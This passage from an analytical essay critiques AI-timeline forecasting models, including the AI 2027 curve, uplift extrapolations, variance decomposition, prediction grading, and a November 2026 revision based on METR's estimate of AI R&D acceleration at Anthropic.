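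AI Futures Project replied that the starting length should not be changed alone. If doublings get faster as AI improves, a less capable AI must be at an earlier, slower point on the curve. In the example, an AI that can do only 1-hour tasks should need 6.7 months for its first doubling and 6 for its second. The wait then rises from 29 months to 36, a larger increase than with steady growth. For an AI starting at 1 second, the wait would be 201 months instead of 52.

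The reply is a good defence of the curve, but the 10% is still just as much of a guess. The reply also means that the starting length and the doubling time aren't separate inputs, so anyone who varies one without the other gets a misleading answer.

The main argument for acceleration is that an AI better than humans at every coding task would have an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. Lifland also argues that very long tasks mostly require the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at them will improve at many long tasks at once. These are reasons to expect acceleration at some point, but they don't establish when it starts or how strong it is.

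To choose a number for a later version, Lifland estimated how hard different doublings would be before checking what the estimates implied. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30% less. In the 2-hour example, a 7% reduction gives a wait of 32 months and a 30% reduction gives 18. Lifland settled on 8%, partly because 30% fitted past data badly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends.

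titotal had also found a bug. Fixing it would have delayed the superhuman coder by about nine months. With all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, and a few of the authors' own, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. AI Futures Project paid each critic $500 and maintained that a flawed model together with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone. That may be true, but a forecast that moves by more than two years when outsiders check it deserved less confidence than its first readers probably gave it.

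### Dividing the variance among the inputs

To find which input contributes most to the uncertainty, the analyst gives every input a realistic range, runs the model on many combinations of values, and calculates how much the average answer varies with each input, averaging over the values of the others. Changing each input by an arbitrary amount doesn't show which one contributes most.

In the example, the starting length is 1 or 4 hours, the first doubling takes 4 or 8 months, and each later doubling takes either the same time as the one before or 10% less. The eight combinations give waits of 17 to 59 months. The first doubling time accounts for 72% of the variance in the wait, the starting length for 12%, acceleration for 12%, and interactions among the three for the remaining 4%.

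These shares depend on the ranges, which are also judgements. If the modeller were sure that the first doubling takes 5 to 7 months, and used those two values instead, its share would fall to 41%. A parameter can look unimportant only because somebody was overconfident about it, as with algorithmic progress in Cotra's model. If a few of a model's runs put the date a century away, they will dominate the variance, so it is better to divide the variance of the logarithm of the wait.

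### Replacing the structure

The AI Futures Model, the successor to the AI 2027 models, has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight. It also reports that one parameter of the larger model, which controls whether doublings get faster, could move the date of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049. (A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.) The two models forecast different milestones, so the difference between their dates doesn't cleanly measure the effect of model structure. But the simpler model omits the most sensitive parameter and still forecasts nearly full automation of AI R&D within about six years, which suggests that fairly short timelines don't depend on that parameter alone.

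Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two alternatives to the time horizon in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of replacing one of these estimates with another figure that AI Futures Project mentions.

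| Change | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound | 44 |
| Uplift today is 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| The required uplift is 32, as in the full model | 25 |

The forecast depends little on the required uplift, which is an advantage over using time horizons, where nobody knows what length would be enough. It depends most on today's uplift, which should be measurable in principle, but the available figures come from one small experiment, staff surveys and the opinions of researchers whom Kokotajlo respects.

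All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and ran them through the same larger model. A shared belief about the right date could have influenced each one. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been biased toward their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

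### Scoring the dated claims

*AI 2027* made many predictions about 2025 and 2026, which its authors have been grading. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that overall progress has been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Progress was surprisingly slow on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score that summer was about 75%.

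The grade depends on how the claims are combined. According to the forum copy of the grading, averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, while individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario put automated coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 58% of that pace it would arrive in about April 2028, and at 84% in about May 2027, so the choice of method moves the date by nearly a year.

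The grade also depends on which claims are counted. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the scenario's defenders replied that AI company revenue had since overtaken the prediction. AI Futures Project added that the authors had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before an experiment by METR suggested it was lower, and that later lowering the starting point made the grade look worse. The largest miss was public attention to AI, but a commenter on the forum copy of the August update noted that a lack of public attention doesn't slow AI's improvement. By August the authors put the overall pace at 70–90%.

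These grades measure how closely the scenario matches reality. To credit the model, the analyst would also have to grade a rival forecast on the same claims, such as a forecast that every trend would continue at its rate before April 2025. Nobody seems to have done this for the full list.

### Running the model on older data

A second test is to run the model from an earlier date and check whether it correctly predicts the following years. The simplest version extends the curve backwards and compares it with earlier measurements. In the AI 2027 dispute, the relevant figures were an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes in early 2025 and METR's figure of about 2 seconds for GPT-3, five years earlier.

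| Assumption | Implied horizon five years earlier |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 0.09 seconds |
| Doubling every 7 months | 2.4 seconds |
| Doubling in 4.5 months now, with each doubling 10% faster than the last | 3.4 seconds |

The accelerating curve fits past data much better than the steady one with the same current doubling time. This simple calculation leaves out the effect of AI on research, but AI Futures Project found the same pattern after fixing the bug titotal had reported. They said they had been lucky that the accelerating version fitted well, because they had never tested the fit before publishing. This makes the fit better evidence than if they had tuned the curve to match. However, a steady 7-month doubling fits about as well, and AI Futures Project gives the oldest data points little weight because METR measured those models on a different set of very short tasks.

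A stricter test would be to use only data up to the end of 2023, for example, choose the parameters from what people knew then, and forecast 2025. This is difficult because modellers remember what happened in 2024, which could influence the parameters they choose.

### Comparison with a plain trend

The natural baseline for these models is a straight line through METR's results on a logarithmic scale, but it has its own measurement problem. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In the 2-hour example, that change alone brings the date forward by seven months. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it.

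Early in 2026 the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The faster trend since 2023 implied about 35 hours after 12 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that in November the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. A trend line with one well-chosen slope therefore did well, although someone still had to choose which period to fit it to.

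The record of AI 2027's accelerating curve is more uneven. It put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes that August, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against the curve. But Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve predicted. That was also longer than the 3.4 hours LEAP's median expert expected for the end of 2026. By November the curve put the horizon at months, well beyond a working week.

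In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that both the curve and the trend line exaggerate what AI can do in practice. On real tasks inside AI companies, the 80% horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and tool failures. Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 curve was more than 100 times too high by that standard, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than in either forecast.

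The underlying figures look better for longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. In both months, doubling the task length lowered success by about 10 points, so a 23-point rise corresponds to roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, which is close to METR's pace. The level was far below METR's, but growth on these tasks may not have been much slower, unless researchers were giving the agents easier work by October.

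METR has also started to test messier work, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present its results for late 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, AI models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Modellers who extrapolate coding horizons to the automation of all research are assuming that this kind of judgement will improve at a similar rate.

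### The November 2026 revision

The August version of the AI Futures Model failed an important test within three months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, the squared error on that forecast was above 0.92.

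The modellers responded by keeping the August model and discarding every simulated run that didn't match the new estimate. They also ran several simple extrapolations. The model and the extrapolations all now forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would be better off with only these AIs than with only the best human researchers.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
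|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7× speed-up | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's work that is automated | late 2027 |
| Trend in staff estimates of their own uplift | mid-2028 |

The modellers themselves now expect this milestone in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

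The filtered result needs particular caution because the August model gave the observation such a low probability that few runs pass the filter, and those have the most extreme parameters. If progress sped up for a reason that the model leaves out, these runs match the November observation by accident and may be wrong about 2027. The modellers investigated why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later.

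Most of the change comes from a single new input, also an expert judgement. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, barely above the modellers' own figure for May, and much of the reason for the revision would disappear. A useful swap test would rerun the filter at both ends of METR's range.

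Outsiders can't check the estimate itself because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public part includes a statistical estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

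Other forecasters shifted their estimates in the same direction, but by less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also suggests that people surprised by METR's report should have updated months earlier.

### If the date turns out to be right

Even if a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the AI 2027 model might not deserve credit for the forecast. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. If a modeller already expects 2027 and adjusts the parameters until the model outputs that date, the model deserves no credit, because the modeller's intuition alone would have given an equally accurate forecast.

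A model with a few adjustable parameters can produce almost any date in several ways. In the 2-hour example, someone who wants an answer of 29 months can assume steady doublings of 4.6 months, or a first doubling of 6 months with each later one 10% faster. At most one of these assumptions can be true, and we can't tell which from the final date. Intermediate predictions can help. After 15 months, steady doublings would give 19-hour tasks and accelerating ones 13-hour tasks. But METR's measurements may not be precise enough to distinguish 19 hours from 13, so a modeller would need several such predictions.

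Besides the code and settings that any forecaster should keep, these modellers should record the date they would give without the model, their reasons for each parameter, and any final adjustment by hand. The adjustments can be large. For the original superhuman-coder model, Lifland published a median of 2030, but a later run of the model gave December 2028. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected an even more capable AI in 2027, which would make the adjustment a mistake. Because he published both dates, anyone will be able to score the adjustment separately from the model.

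Open code also lets critics swap in inputs that the modellers didn't try. In *The practical value of flawed models*, an analyst describes rerunning the AI 2027 simulation, before titotal's critique appeared, with the chance of accelerating growth set to about zero. Cotra and Davidson had published each growth rate separately, so Crox could trace much of the error in the older forecasts to algorithmic progress, replace the rates that had turned out wrong, and keep the rest.
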